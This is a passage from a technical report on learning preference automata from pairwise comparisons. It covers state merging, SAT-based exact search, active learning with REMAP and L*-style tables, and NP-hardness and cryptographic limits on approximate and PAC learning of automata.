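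This happens because the algorithm treats missing information as incomparability in step 2. Adding a new word helps only if the answers also show which existing words are equally good. Otherwise, it may be safer to leave the new word out.

### The bee-robot experiment

Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on the six-state automaton for the garden. The program generated random words by repeatedly adding t, d or o or stopping, each with probability one quarter. No people took part, and every comparison agreed with the true automaton. Rahmani and Fu drew ten random samples at each of eight sample sizes. They compared each word with a third of the others in one experiment and with half in a second.

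| Words | True automaton found, one third | Time, one third | True automaton found, one half | Time, one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 0.05 s | 1 of 10 | 0.05 s |
| 100 | 3 of 10 | 0.2 s | 3 of 10 | 0.1 s |
| 200 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 s | 9 of 10 | 0.7 s |
| 300 | 3 of 10 | 2 s | 7 of 10 | 3 s |
| 400 | 4 of 10 | 5 s | 10 of 10 | 9 s |
| 500 | 4 of 10 | 10 s | 9 of 10 | 16 s |
| 600 | 8 of 10 | 19 s | 9 of 10 | 25 s |
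| 700 | 9 of 10 | 29 s | 10 of 10 | 40 s |

The algorithm found the true automaton for every characteristic sample, as the theorem requires. It also succeeded on some others. In each experiment, for example, none of the ten samples with 100 words was characteristic, but the algorithm found the true automaton for three of them.

More words did not always help. With a third of the comparisons, the number of successes fell from six at 200 words to three at 300. With only ten samples, the drop could be chance. But from 300 words on, every sample in that experiment that wasn't characteristic failed only condition 4, which suggests that missing links were the problem. The missing links were probably in the rank for words with only tulips. The program generates a word of n tulips with probability (1/4)ⁿ⁺¹, so a sample of several hundred words contains only a few of them. If the comparisons don't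 link one of these to the rest, it gets a rank of its own.

The experiment used far more comparisons than most people would be willing to make. If each of 200 words is compared with 100 others and every comparison counts for both words, there are 200 × 100 / 2 = 10,000 comparisons, and more if some count for only one word. At ten seconds each, making 10,000 comparisons to learn a six-state automaton would take a person nearly 28 hours.

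Most of these comparisons are redundant. For 200 words in four ranks, 196 links between equally good words are enough to form the groups, and four strict comparisons are enough to order them. These 200 comparisons would take about half an hour and give the algorithm the same groups and order, but someone would have to know which ones to ask for.

### Exact search with a SAT solver

A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist. The hardness proof for accepted and rejected words turned such logic problems into samples. Exact search does the reverse, turning a sample into a logic problem.

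Marijn Heule and Sicco Verwer published the standard translation for accepted and rejected words in 2010. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) sets it out condition by condition. The version for comparisons below was constructed for this report on the same pattern. The numbers are for a sample with 2,000 prefixes, a three-letter alphabet and a six-state automaton.

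| Variable | True if | Number |
|---|---|---|
| reach(u, i) | prefix u leads to state i | 12,000 |
| step(a, i, j) | letter a leads from state i to state j | 108 |
| above(i, j) | state i ranks above state j | 36 |
| same(i, j) | states i and j have the same rank | 36 |

The variables have to describe a proper automaton. The empty word must lead to state 1, every prefix must lead to exactly one state, and every letter must lead from each state to exactly one state. If prefix u leads to state i and letter a leads from i to j, then the prefix ua must lead to j.

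The ranks must also form a partial order. No state is above itself, and if i is above j and j is above k, then i is above k. States with the same rank have the same states above and below them.

The comparisons supply the remaining conditions. If the sample records that u is better than v, then for every pair of states i and j:

not reach(u, i), or not reach(v, j), or above(i, j)

In other words, if u ends in i and v ends in j, state i must rank above state j. If u and v are equally good, same(i, j) replaces above(i, j). If they are incomparable, three such conditions rule out i ranking above j, j ranking above i, and the two ranking equally.

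Six states give 36 pairs of states, so 10,000 strict comparisons produce 360,000 conditions. The rest of the translation adds about 105,000, mostly for transitions along the prefix tree. The full problem has about 12,000 variables and 465,000 conditions. SAT solvers often handle larger problems, so size alone is no obstacle.

The search begins with a small number of states and adds one each time the solver proves that no solution exists, so the first solution is a smallest consistent automaton. Two prefixes need different states if the answers show that adding the same ending to both gives words that are not equally good. If this holds for every pair in a set of prefixes, the automaton needs at least as many states as there are prefixes in the set, and the search can begin with that number. In the earlier example of a square with one diagonal, the empty word, v₁, v₂ and v₃ form such a set,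 so the search can begin with four states.

Unlike state merging, the solver doesn't treat missing information as incomparability. In the example with aaaa, it can give that word the blue rank, so the true four-state machine remains a solution. But if the sample never compares two ranks, the solver may order them arbitrarily.

### How large an automaton solvers can find

Like brute force, a solver can waste much of its time on automata that differ only in the names of their states. Ulyantsev and colleagues prevent this by numbering the states in the order that a systematic search from the start, such as a breadth-first search, reaches them. In their tests on automata with 13 states, breadth-first numbering reduced the average time from 1,146 seconds to 196. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Confidence Oracles* (2023) reports that Heule and Verwer found in their experiments that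 adding conditions that already follow from the others can also help.

Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), in *DFAMiner*, made the problem smaller before the solver starts. Their program merges prefixes with the same label if exactly the same continuations follow them. For automata with ten states, this reduced the average prefix tree from 1,349 states to about 500, and the program was about three times as fast as earlier tools. They tested it on 100 random samples for each size, with two letters and 50 words per state:

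| States | Average time | Solved within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 s | 100% |
| 8 | 1.3 s | 100% |
| 10 | 18 s | 100% |
| 12 | 144 s | 100% |
| 13 | 390 s | 99% |
| 14 | 810 s | 76% |
| 15 | 1,060 s | 37% |
| 16 | 1,168 s | 4% |

The solver took 18 seconds for ten states, while trying all 10²⁰ transition tables at a million a second would take about three million years. But the solver's running time still grows exponentially. Between 10 and 13 states, each additional state made the search almost three times as long. At that rate, 20 states would take about six days. The averages for larger automata don't show this growth because the program stopped each run after 20 minutes.

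Results also depend on the test. Ulyantsev and colleagues reported an average of about 15 minutes for 20 states, also with two letters and 50 words per state. They set a time limit of an hour and may have left unsolved samples out of the average. When Dell'Erba and colleagues ran an existing tool based on that work with a limit of 20 minutes, it solved only 1 per cent of the samples with 16 states. The time limits differ, but the way each group generated its words probably matters too.

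The newest results are in Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager's *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026). Their program solved almost all of an established set of test problems, with automata of 4 to 23 states, within 200 seconds each. An earlier program of the same type could solve only about half.

Laumen and colleagues' program starts by giving the solver only part of the data. It finds a small automaton that fits those words and then checks it against the rest. If the automaton misclassifies a word, the program adds that word and its prefixes to the solver's data and searches again. The final automaton fits all the data, and no smaller one does, because none fits even the part given to the solver.

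The same approach would work for comparisons. The solver could start with a few hundred of the 10,000 and receive others only when its current automaton gets them wrong. If most of the comparisons are redundant, as in the bee-robot experiment, it might never need the rest.

These tests all used accepted and rejected words, so they are only a rough guide to how solvers would perform on comparisons. With six states, a verdict on a single word takes six conditions. A strict comparison takes 36 and links two words whose ranks are both unknown, which may make the search harder. But if the answers already sort the words into a few ranks that are known to differ, the translation can treat the ranks as labels, and four labels carry more information than a choice between accepted and rejected.

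Another way to keep the search small is to look for several small automata that together explain the examples. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) uses a compressed prefix tree to do this and reports much faster searches. This approach might suit preferences made up of separate goals, since each goal could have its own automaton.

### Which procedure to use

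Exact search is the better choice for a small automaton and a sample with many missing links. With a two-letter alphabet, a user can expect it to work for up to about a dozen states, and sometimes twenty or more. Unlike state merging, it can also prove that no smaller model fits. State merging is better for large automata and large samples, provided that the answers link almost all equally good words. It always finishes in polynomial time, and its result always reproduces the sample if the answers are correct.

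State merging and the solver also work well together. State merging quickly finds a consistent automaton, which gives an upper bound on the number of states needed. Suppose it has nine states, and there are seven prefixes that must all lead to different states. At least seven states are then necessary, so the solver only has to try seven and eight. If the upper and lower bounds are equal, the automaton from state merging is already as small as possible and no search is needed.

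Some failures of state merging are visible in the result:

- **Missing transitions or states without a rank.** The sample doesn't cover the whole automaton.
- **A rank with only one or two words.** The words may belong to another rank, with the answers that would link them missing.
- **A different automaton when the letters are in a different order.** The order affects which merges the algorithm tries first. If two orders give automata that disagree about some pair of words, at least one of them is wrong.

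Exact search has no such signs, because it always returns a complete automaton of the smallest possible size. But several automata of that size may fit the sample, and the solver returns only one of them. Ulyantsev and colleagues measured how often this happens for samples of accepted and rejected words. With ten states, 99 of 100 random samples had more than one smallest automaton when each sample had 50 words, 43 did with 100 words, and 12 did with 250. A user can check for this by ruling out the first solution and running the solver again.

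A user can test a particular prediction directly. Suppose the learned automaton ranks x above y. The user adds both words to the prefix tree, requires that x is not ranked above y, and runs the solver with the same number of states. If there is no solution, every consistent automaton of that size ranks x above y.

This still depends on the assumed size. In the sample with four correct answers, every consistent automaton with two states ranks ab equal to the empty word. With three states, the solver can give ab its own state and any rank. The test is therefore worth repeating with at least one more state than the smallest consistent model has.

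## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

When two automata of the same size both fit a fixed sample, asking the person to compare two words that the automata rank differently can decide between them. The hardness result also doesn't apply to a learner that can ask such questions. In the colouring proof, the sample doesn't determine which vertex letters lead to the same state, and the learner has to find an arrangement that needs few states. A learner that can ask questions can instead add the same ending to v₁ and v₃ and have the person compare the two resulting words. If the person doesn't find them equally good, v₁ and v₃ lead to different states. This doesn't give a fast way to colour graphs, because whoever answers has to follow some small automaton, and finding one that fits the sample is as hard as colouring the graph.

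Even when comparisons are well chosen, a simple preference can take a great many to learn. Suppose a person finds all words equally good except one ten-letter word, which is better. An alphabet of three letters gives 59,049 words of that length, and each comparison tests at most two of them. In the worst case, a learner needs nearly 30,000 comparisons to find the special word, although an automaton with twelve states can represent the preference. Most active learning algorithms therefore also use equivalence queries, in which the learner presents its current model and the teacher either confirms that it is right everywhere or gives a counterexample. If the learner here proposed that all words are equally good, the counterexample would reveal the special word.

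### L* and its table

Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, learns an ordinary automaton from equivalence queries and membership queries. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a particular word. L* keeps the answers in a table with rows labeled by prefixes and columns labeled by endings. Each entry records whether the automaton accepts the prefix followed by the ending. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. If two prefixes have the same row, L* treats them as leading to the same state until an answer shows otherwise.

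The main rows stand for the states found so far. Extra rows extend each main prefix by one letter and so show where the transitions lead. Before L* builds a model, the table has to pass two checks:

- **Closed.** Every extra row matches some main row. If one doesn't, it belongs to a new state, and L* moves its prefix to the main rows.
- **Consistent.** If two main rows match, they still match after the same letter extends both prefixes. If they don't, L* adds a column for the ending that separates them. (This is a property of the table, unlike the consistency of a model with a sample.)

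Each distinct main row then becomes a state. If the teacher answers the equivalence query with a counterexample, L* adds that word and all its prefixes to the main rows and continues.

### REMAP

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, replace the membership queries with preference queries. Their algorithm, REMAP, learns a Moore machine, which is an automaton that gives every state an output. If the outputs are ranks from best to worst, this is a preference automaton without incomparable ranks. A comparison doesn't reveal the rank of either word, so the entries of REMAP's table are unknowns:

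1. Give every new word in the table its own unknown, and sort the words with preference queries, much as a sorting program compares numbers.
2. Merge the unknowns of equally good words. At most one unknown per rank remains.
3. Check whether the table is closed and consistent. If not, extend it as in L* and go back to step 1.
4. Make each different main row a state. A constraint solver chooses a rank for each remaining unknown that respects the order from step 1.
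5. Ask an equivalence query. If the teacher gives a counterexample, add it and its prefixes to the table, record its true rank and go back to step 1.

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate this with two letters, a and b, and two ranks, good and bad. A word is good if it consists of any number of a's followed by one b, and bad otherwise. For example, a could stand for waiting and b for a delivery, after which the robot should stop.

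The table starts with the empty word, a, and b. The answers show that the empty word and a are equally good and that b is better, which leaves two unknowns, x and y, with y greater than x. The row for b matches no main row, so the table isn't closed. REMAP makes b a main row and adds ba and bb, which turn out to be as good as the empty word. The table now passes both checks and gives a two-state model, in which b leads from the start to the good state and either letter leads from there back to the start.

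The model wrongly ranks bab as good, so the teacher returns it as a counterexample with its true rank. REMAP adds b, ba and bab to the main rows. The empty word and ba now have the same row, but adding b to them gives a good word in one case and a bad word in the other. The table is no longer consistent, so REMAP adds a column for the ending b:

| Main row | Prefix alone | Prefix followed by b | State |
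|---|---|---|---|
| empty word | x | y | start |
| b | y | x | first delivery just made |
| ba | x | x | carried on after a delivery |
| bab | x | x | carried on after a delivery |

The three different rows are the three states of the true automaton. The run takes two equivalence queries and involves 14 different words.

### How many questions REMAP needs

Every counterexample shows either that the model has too few states or that the solver chose a wrong rank. If the true automaton has n states and r ranks, the number of states can rise at most n − 1 times, and the number of ranks known for certain can rise at most r times. From this, Hsiung and colleagues derive a limit of n + r − 1 equivalence queries.

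The number of preference queries depends on the size of the table. Let m be the length of the longest counterexample and s the number of letters. Closing the table produces at most n main rows, and each counterexample adds at most m more. Every main row also appears with each letter added, and there are at most n columns. The table therefore contains at most

(n + m(n + r − 1)) × (1 + s) × n

different words. Sorting N words takes a number of comparisons of order N log N. For a fixed alphabet and number of ranks, REMAP thus needs preference queries of order mn² log(mn²).

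For an automaton with five states, three ranks and three letters, REMAP needs at most 7 equivalence queries if no counterexample has more than ten letters, and its table has at most 75 × 4 × 5 = 1,500 words. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, sorting N words took about 0.21 × N × ln N comparisons. At that rate, 1,500 words would take about 2,300 comparisons, or about six and a half hours at ten seconds each.

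A person could save some of this time, because sorting is wasteful when there are few ranks. With three ranks, the learner can compare each new word with one known to be in the middle rank. "Better" puts the new word in the top rank and "worse" puts it in the bottom rank, so 1,500 words need about 1,500 comparisons.

### Random tests instead of equivalence queries

The equivalence query is the less realistic of the two questions. In the experiments, a program answered it by comparing the learner's automaton with the true one, but a person has no written automaton to compare with. Hsiung and colleagues therefore also analyse a version with random tests. In each round, the teacher draws random words and checks whether the learner's automaton ranks them correctly. An error serves as the counterexample, and if there are no errors, the learner stops.

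The price is that the guarantee becomes approximate. Suppose the final model may misrank at most a share ε of words, and the procedure may fail to achieve this with probability at most δ. Round k then needs

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + k ln 2)

test words, rounded up. If ε and δ are both 5 per cent, that means 74 words in the first round, 88 in the second and 157 in the seventh. All seven rounds of the example together take at most 811.

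The first round uses 74 tests because a model that misranks more than 5 per cent of words has a probability below 0.95⁷⁴, or about 2.2 per cent, of passing 74 independent tests. Each later round is long enough to halve the permitted risk of accepting such a model, so the total risk stays below 5 per cent however many rounds there are.

The guarantee covers only words drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and it applies to the ranks of single words rather than to comparisons between them. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of ranking each of two independent words wrongly, it may compare almost 10 per cent of such pairs incorrectly.

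To test a prediction, the learner can ask the person to compare the test word with a known word of the rank the model predicts, so the person doesn't have to name a rank. If the person finds the two words equally good, the prediction is right. The 811 tests then require 811 further comparisons.

### Experiments in OfficeWorld and CraftWorld

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks from two simulated grid worlds. Four were in OfficeWorld, where an agent might have to bring coffee and mail to a particular room, and the other ten were in CraftWorld, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft where the agent collects materials and makes objects in a certain order. Each task was defined by a reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards according to what the agent has done so far. A program acted as the teacher and answered every preference query by running both sequences through the task's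 reward machine.

Hsiung and colleagues ran REMAP 100 times on each task. With exact equivalence queries, it found the true machine every time, as the theorem guarantees. With random tests, the share of runs that found it approached 100 per cent as the number of tests per round increased. They counted a machine as correct if it made no mistakes on a test set of about 35,000 sequences for the simpler tasks and up to 24.6 million for the others. As the number of tests grew, agents trained on the learned machines came to earn as much reward as agents trained on the true ones.

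For the same table, L* would need one membership query per word, since each answer gives the word's label directly. REMAP's trend implies about one and a half comparisons per word at 1,500 words, which is surprisingly few given that a comparison is a weaker kind of answer than a label. These results assume a perfect teacher.

### Relaxing the assumptions

REMAP needs a teacher who never contradicts an earlier answer, a total order (one with no incomparable pairs), and counterexamples that come with their true rank. Giving the rank takes more than a comparison, because the teacher has to know, for instance, that a word belongs in the second of three ranks. Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024), in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, call this strong feedback. With weak feedback, the teacher would say only that the model's value for the word is wrong, which rules out fewer models.

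To learn only the order, a learner does not need the true rank. The counterexample can instead be a pair of words that the model compares wrongly. After the learner adds both words and their prefixes to the table, its next model must compare the two words correctly. By the argument behind L*, any other model that fits a closed and consistent table has more states than the one built from it, so each counterexample leads to a model with more states. Learning an automaton with n states therefore takes at most n equivalence queries.

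The table method doesn't need a total order either. Rahmani and Fu name active learning as future work for their automata, and the method carries over quite directly because its two checks use only which words are equally good. Sorting fails if some pairs are incomparable, but the learner can instead compare each new word with one known word from each rank until it finds an equally good one.

The garden shows how this would work. If the owner's counterexamples are as short as possible, the run could go as follows:

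| Model | Number of states | Wrong comparison | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | dt equally good as t | incomparable |
| Second | 5 | oo equally good as dt | oo is worse |
| Third | 6 | none | |

The first model ignores daisies and orchids that come before the first tulip. The second counts them but treats a start with orchids as a start with daisies. The third is the canonical automaton.

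The final table has 52 words, none longer than four letters. Once the learner knows that dt has a rank of its own, it can compare each new word with dt first. A better word probably meets goal p1, an incomparable one p3, and a worse one p4. A comparison with a known word of that rank confirms the guess. The table takes about a hundred comparisons, or 17 minutes at ten seconds each. Rahmani and Fu's algorithm needed about 10,000 comparisons of random words to find the same automaton in nine samples out of ten.

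Replacing the three equivalence queries with random tests adds at most 264 comparisons, which brings the total time to about an hour. Longer counterexamples would add somewhat more. But the result is no longer certain. If the test words come from the same distribution as in the bee-robot experiment, the five-state model misranks 1 word in 24, which is within the 5 per cent limit, so the learner could stop there and still meet the guarantee. The 88 tests in the second round would have about a 2 per cent chance of missing every error.

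Preferences with infinitely many ranks need a different algorithm. Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas's Quintic can learn automata that score a word by summing the values of the states on its run. An automaton with a single state worth −1 represents "shorter is better", which no preference automaton can. A comparison of two sums may not show whether two table entries are equal, so Quintic has to guess and backtrack if a guess leads to a contradiction. A complete search of this kind takes a lot of computation.

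### Mixing comparisons with yes-or-no labels

Sometimes the aim is to learn which sequences are acceptable, and the preference order matters only for what it reveals about acceptability. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a person never prefers an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one, so if x is better than y and y is acceptable, x must be acceptable too. Its learner allows incomparable pairs. At each step, the learner estimates how many candidate automata a preference query and a membership query would each rule out, then chooses between them based on those estimates and the effort each kind of query requires.

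Comparisons alone don't show which sequences a person finds acceptable, because someone who accepts everything and someone who accepts nothing may have the same preferences. Likewise, a preference automaton shows which of two plans is better but not whether either is good enough.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to learn that after stepping in water it must dry off before visiting a charging station. A standard version of L* used 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries. When a membership query was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison, Shah and colleagues' learner used fewer than 11 membership queries, though more questions overall. It used about two additional comparisons for each membership query it avoided. The answers again came from a program, which gave "incomparable" about one time in ten.

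### Asking only questions that separate two models

A learner can avoid equivalence queries if it knows roughly how large the true model is. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, do this for temporal logic formulas. Their learner lists all formulas up to a given size that fit the answers so far and takes the simplest as its hypothesis. It then looks for a sequence of events that the hypothesis and another listed formula classify differently, and asks whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas. If no such sequence exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the other one without asking a question.

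For example, a delivery robot should follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the learner's hypothesis requires only that a delivery come sometime after each pickup. The sequence pickup, pickup, delivery satisfies this hypothesis but breaks the real rule, so when the user rejects it, the learner can eliminate the hypothesis.

In tests on 36 target formulas, the learner found a correct formula in every run when it compared its hypothesis with all rivals. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence of events was allowed and 12.5 in simulated environments, where only some sequences are possible. Both figures include ten initial random sequences. The largest searches covered 5.1 million formulas. However, Roy and Huang always set the size limit one above the target's size, which a real user wouldn't know. For a target of size seven, raising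 the limit by one more increased the list to 31 million formulas and memory use to 3.4 gigabytes.

The learner could also ask for hints in ordinary language, such as whether something required was missing. Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16 per cent. Incorrect hints did not harm identification if the learner used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. If it used them to exclude formulas, the success rate fell to between 54 and 74 per cent.

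A similar method should work for comparisons, with a SAT solver in place of the list. The solver searches for a second automaton that fits all the answers, stays within the size limit and represents a different preference. Running the two automata side by side reveals a pair of words they compare differently, and the person's answer rules out at least one of the automata. If no second automaton exists, the first one represents the true preference, provided the size limit was high enough.

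This replaces equivalence queries with exact search, so the computation may again take exponential time. When Roy and Huang tried a SAT solver in their setting with a size limit of nine, only two of eight runs finished within ten minutes. All eight had found a correct formula by then, but in the other six the solver was still ruling out other encodings of formulas it had seen. The number of questions can also be large, as the example with one special word shows.

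Roy and Huang's experiments also show that random tests can miss wrong formulas. A version that stopped as soon as none of the three top-ranked rivals led to a question often returned a wrong formula. When any sequence was allowed, 60 random tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests only 21. The wrong formulas that passed were wrong on at most 0.2 per cent of random runs. An agent that plans its actions might still reach those runs, because planning favours sequences that the model ranks highly, however rare they are at random.

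### Whether people can answer

There is little direct evidence that people can answer such questions reliably and in such numbers. Hsiung and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Roy and Huang all used a program as the teacher, and Roy and Huang leave a study with human users for future work. Shah and colleagues argue that people are more accurate at comparing than at labelling, and cite research on tasks that include assessing medical images. Two images are easier to take in than two sequences of a dozen events, so it is unclear how far their argument applies to sequences.

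The table method also relies heavily on the answer "equally good". In the garden run, 48 of the 52 words get their rank from it. A person who slightly prefers one of two tulip-only routes might say so, and the learner would then create a rank that the owner never intended. Even rare mistakes add up. Someone who answers correctly 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of getting a hundred answers right in a row, and practically no chance of getting 2,300 right.

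Some questions may make no sense to the person, because the learner fills its table by combining prefixes and endings mechanically and may produce a sequence that could never happen. Roy and Huang avoid this by asking only about possible sequences. However, an unanswered question leaves a gap in a table, and with enough gaps the learner must again search for a small automaton that fits incomplete data.

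The teacher could be a dataset or a language model instead of a person. Hsiung and colleagues suggest drawing comparisons from traffic footage, for example by ranking drivers' responses to debris on the road by how common they are. Such sources can supply thousands of comparisons, but the learner then recovers the preferences implied by that source, which may differ from those of the person it is meant to serve.

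An agent's behaviour can sometimes take the place of answers. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to infer a reward machine from the way an agent acts. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two histories, the machine must be in a different state after each. A SAT solver searches for a machine that separates all such pairs. If the environment has p places and the machine has at most u states, histories of up to p × u² steps contain enough information, which is 144 steps for 16 places and three states. An active version reduces the amount of data by asking for extensions of particular histories. The method assumes that the agent acts optimally for its rewards, up to a controlled amount of randomness. Because different reward machines can lead to the same behaviour, the method recovers one that explains what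 the agent does, but not necessarily the one that the agent's designer had in mind.

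## Accepting a model that is larger or only approximately right

If the sample is fixed and the preferences need too many states for a solver, one could settle for less than the smallest consistent automaton. A somewhat larger one might still be readable, and one that gets a few comparisons wrong might still be useful. Neither concession makes learning easy in the worst case, though it is less clear how far worst-case results apply to people's preferences.

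### Allowing extra states

Let opt be the number of states in the smallest automaton that fits a sample of accepted and rejected words. Gold's result rules out a fast algorithm that always finds an automaton with exactly opt states. Li and Vazirani showed in 1988 that it is still NP-hard to come within a factor of 9/8 of opt. Pitt and Warmuth (1993) showed in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial* that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent automaton with fewer than opt^k states for all samples, whatever the constant k. With k = 3, for example, even a guarantee that allows up to 999 states when opt is 10 is impossible to meet for all samples.

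The result holds even for a two-letter alphabet. It also holds if the algorithm may return a regular expression or a nondeterministic automaton (one that can have several possible next states for the same letter), even though these are sometimes far smaller than any equivalent deterministic automaton.

Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, measure the gap against n, the total number of letters in the sample. For any constant ε above zero, they prove that it is NP-hard to distinguish between two cases:

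- some automaton with n^ε states is consistent with the sample;
- every consistent automaton has at least n^(1−ε) states.

With ε = 1/4 and a sample of 100 million letters, that would be the difference between a hundred states and a million. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size. The prefix tree, which memorises the sample, has at most n + 1 states, so it always comes within a factor of about n, which is close to the best guarantee a fast algorithm can offer for every sample.

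Particular samples can be much easier than the worst case. In the earlier example, state merging reduced the fifteen-state tree to the true four states. The theorem also concerns the case where the smallest automaton grows with the sample. If the numbers of states and letters stay fixed, brute force takes time proportional to the sample's length, though with an enormous constant factor.

Dumitru and colleagues show that Pitt and Warmuth's conclusion holds even when the sample includes a verdict on every prefix of every word. They leave open whether it holds when the sample consists of all the prefixes of a single word.

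### Where the gap comes from

The proof by Chalermsook and colleagues begins with graph colouring. For a graph with v vertices, it is NP-hard to tell whether v^ε colours are enough or at least v^(1−ε) are needed. The aim is to turn the graph into a sample whose smallest automaton is small in the first case and large in the second.

A simple attempt is to write each vertex as a block of 0s and 1s. An accepted word consists of a vertex's block, a 1 and the same block backwards. A rejected word has the same form, but its two blocks come from different vertices joined by an edge. As in the earlier colouring proof, the blocks of joined vertices must lead to different states, so the automaton needs at least as many states as the graph needs colours. But it also needs states to read the blocks, and there can be so many of these that the total no longer shows whether the graph needs few colours or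 many.

Chalermsook and colleagues solve this by enlarging the graph before translating it. They replace every vertex with a copy of the whole graph, and wherever an edge joined two vertices, they join every vertex of one copy to every vertex of the other. The square with one diagonal has four vertices and needs three colours. The enlarged graph has 16 vertices and needs nine. Replacing each of those 16 vertices with a copy of the original square gives a graph that has 64 vertices and needs 27 colours.

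With more rounds, the number of colours grows roughly as a power of the original number, while a more compact sample keeps the number of states needed to read the blocks at about v⁴. Suppose the original graph needs either at most v^(1/200) colours or at least v^(199/200), and the final graph is a product of 200 copies. The sample then has length n of roughly v²⁰². In the first case, some consistent automaton has at most v⁶ states, or about n^0.03. In the second, every consistent automaton has at least about v¹⁹⁹ states, or about n^0.985. Larger products bring these exponents as close to 0 and 1 as desired.

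### The same gap for comparisons

These results concern accepted and rejected words. Rahmani and Fu's translation extends Pitt and Warmuth's result directly to comparisons because it leaves opt unchanged. It works less well for a bound that depends on the sample's length, because it compares almost every word with every other. For example, a thousand accepted and a thousand rejected words become three million comparisons. This roughly squares the sample's length, so a factor close to the old length is only about the square root of the new one.

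A shorter translation, which is new here, avoids this loss:

1. List the accepted words in any order, and record each as equally good as the next.
2. Do the same with the rejected words.
3. Record the first accepted word as better than the first rejected word.

For p accepted and r rejected words, this gives p + r − 1 comparisons, or 1,999 in the example. No word appears in more than two of them, so the total length at most doubles.

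The smallest size stays the same because, as in Rahmani and Fu's translation, the comparisons put all accepted words in one rank and all rejected words in another. Finding a preference automaton within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is therefore NP-hard too.

The hardness also holds here when no one answers "equally good". We can add a new letter # to the alphabet and record that every accepted word is better than the one-letter word #, and that # is better than every rejected word. These p + r strict comparisons force accepted and rejected words into different states. The smallest preference automaton then has at most one more state than the smallest ordinary one, which is too few to matter for a gap this large.

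### Allowing a small share of errors

A learner might instead aim for an automaton that is right about most new cases. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner sees examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution. With high probability, it must return a model that is wrong on at most a small share of new examples from the same distribution. It must do this for every target and every distribution, in time polynomial in the size of the target and the accuracy and confidence required. Learning is called proper if the model must be the same kind as the target, here an automaton.

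The earlier counting argument suggests one way to do this. A consistent automaton that is small compared with the sample will probably predict well, so the learner only needs to compress the sample somewhat. An algorithm that does this is called an Occam algorithm. Its output may grow polynomially with the size of the target and the length of the words, but it must grow more slowly than the number of examples, for instance as the square root of that number.

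Board and Pitt proved in 1992 that, for automata, the connection also runs the other way: a fast proper PAC learner would yield a fast randomised Occam algorithm. Chalermsook and colleagues combine this with their gap. Suppose an Occam algorithm returns automata of at most

(target size)² × (word length)² × √(number of examples)

states. Take a sample of N words, each of length about log N, for which either some automaton with N^0.1 states is consistent or every consistent automaton has more than N^0.9 states. In the first case, the algorithm returns an automaton with at most N^0.2 × (log N)² × N^0.5 states, up to a constant factor, which is less than N^0.9 once N is large. In the second case it can't return one that small. Counting the states of its output would therefore settle an NP-hard question.

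Chalermsook and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can properly PAC learn automata unless NP = RP, which most researchers consider very unlikely. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever giving a false yes, while answering yes at least half the time when yes is correct. The conclusion involves randomised algorithms because the learner relies on random examples. Pitt and Warmuth's earlier bound was too weak to establish this result. It ruled out learners whose output size is at most a fixed power of the target's size, but not learners that return larger automata when the user asks for greater accuracy.

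### Predicting without an automaton

Sometimes a learner can escape this kind of hardness by writing its answer in a different form. Pitt and Valiant found an example in logical formulas. It is NP-hard to learn a formula such as

(x and y) or (z and w)

if the answer must also consist of two groups joined by "or". But the same formula can be written as

(x or z) and (x or w) and (y or z) and (y or w)

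and a fast algorithm can learn formulas of this second form. Someone who only wants correct predictions might therefore hope that a neural network could succeed where an automaton fails.

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, show that in the worst case it can't, unless standard cryptography is insecure. Their argument uses RSA, a widely used encryption method. The receiver publishes two numbers, N and e, where N is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a number x by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder after division by N. To decrypt the result, the receiver uses a secret exponent d, which is easy to calculate from the primes.

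In a toy version, N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. The number 4 becomes 31, since 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Raising 31 to the seventh power and taking the remainder gives 4 again.

An eavesdropper can encrypt as many numbers as she likes, and each gives her an example of an encrypted number labeled by whether the original was even or odd. If a learner could use such examples to predict whether the original of a new encrypted number is even or odd, slightly but noticeably better than by guessing, then by an earlier theorem about RSA the eavesdropper could decrypt whole messages.

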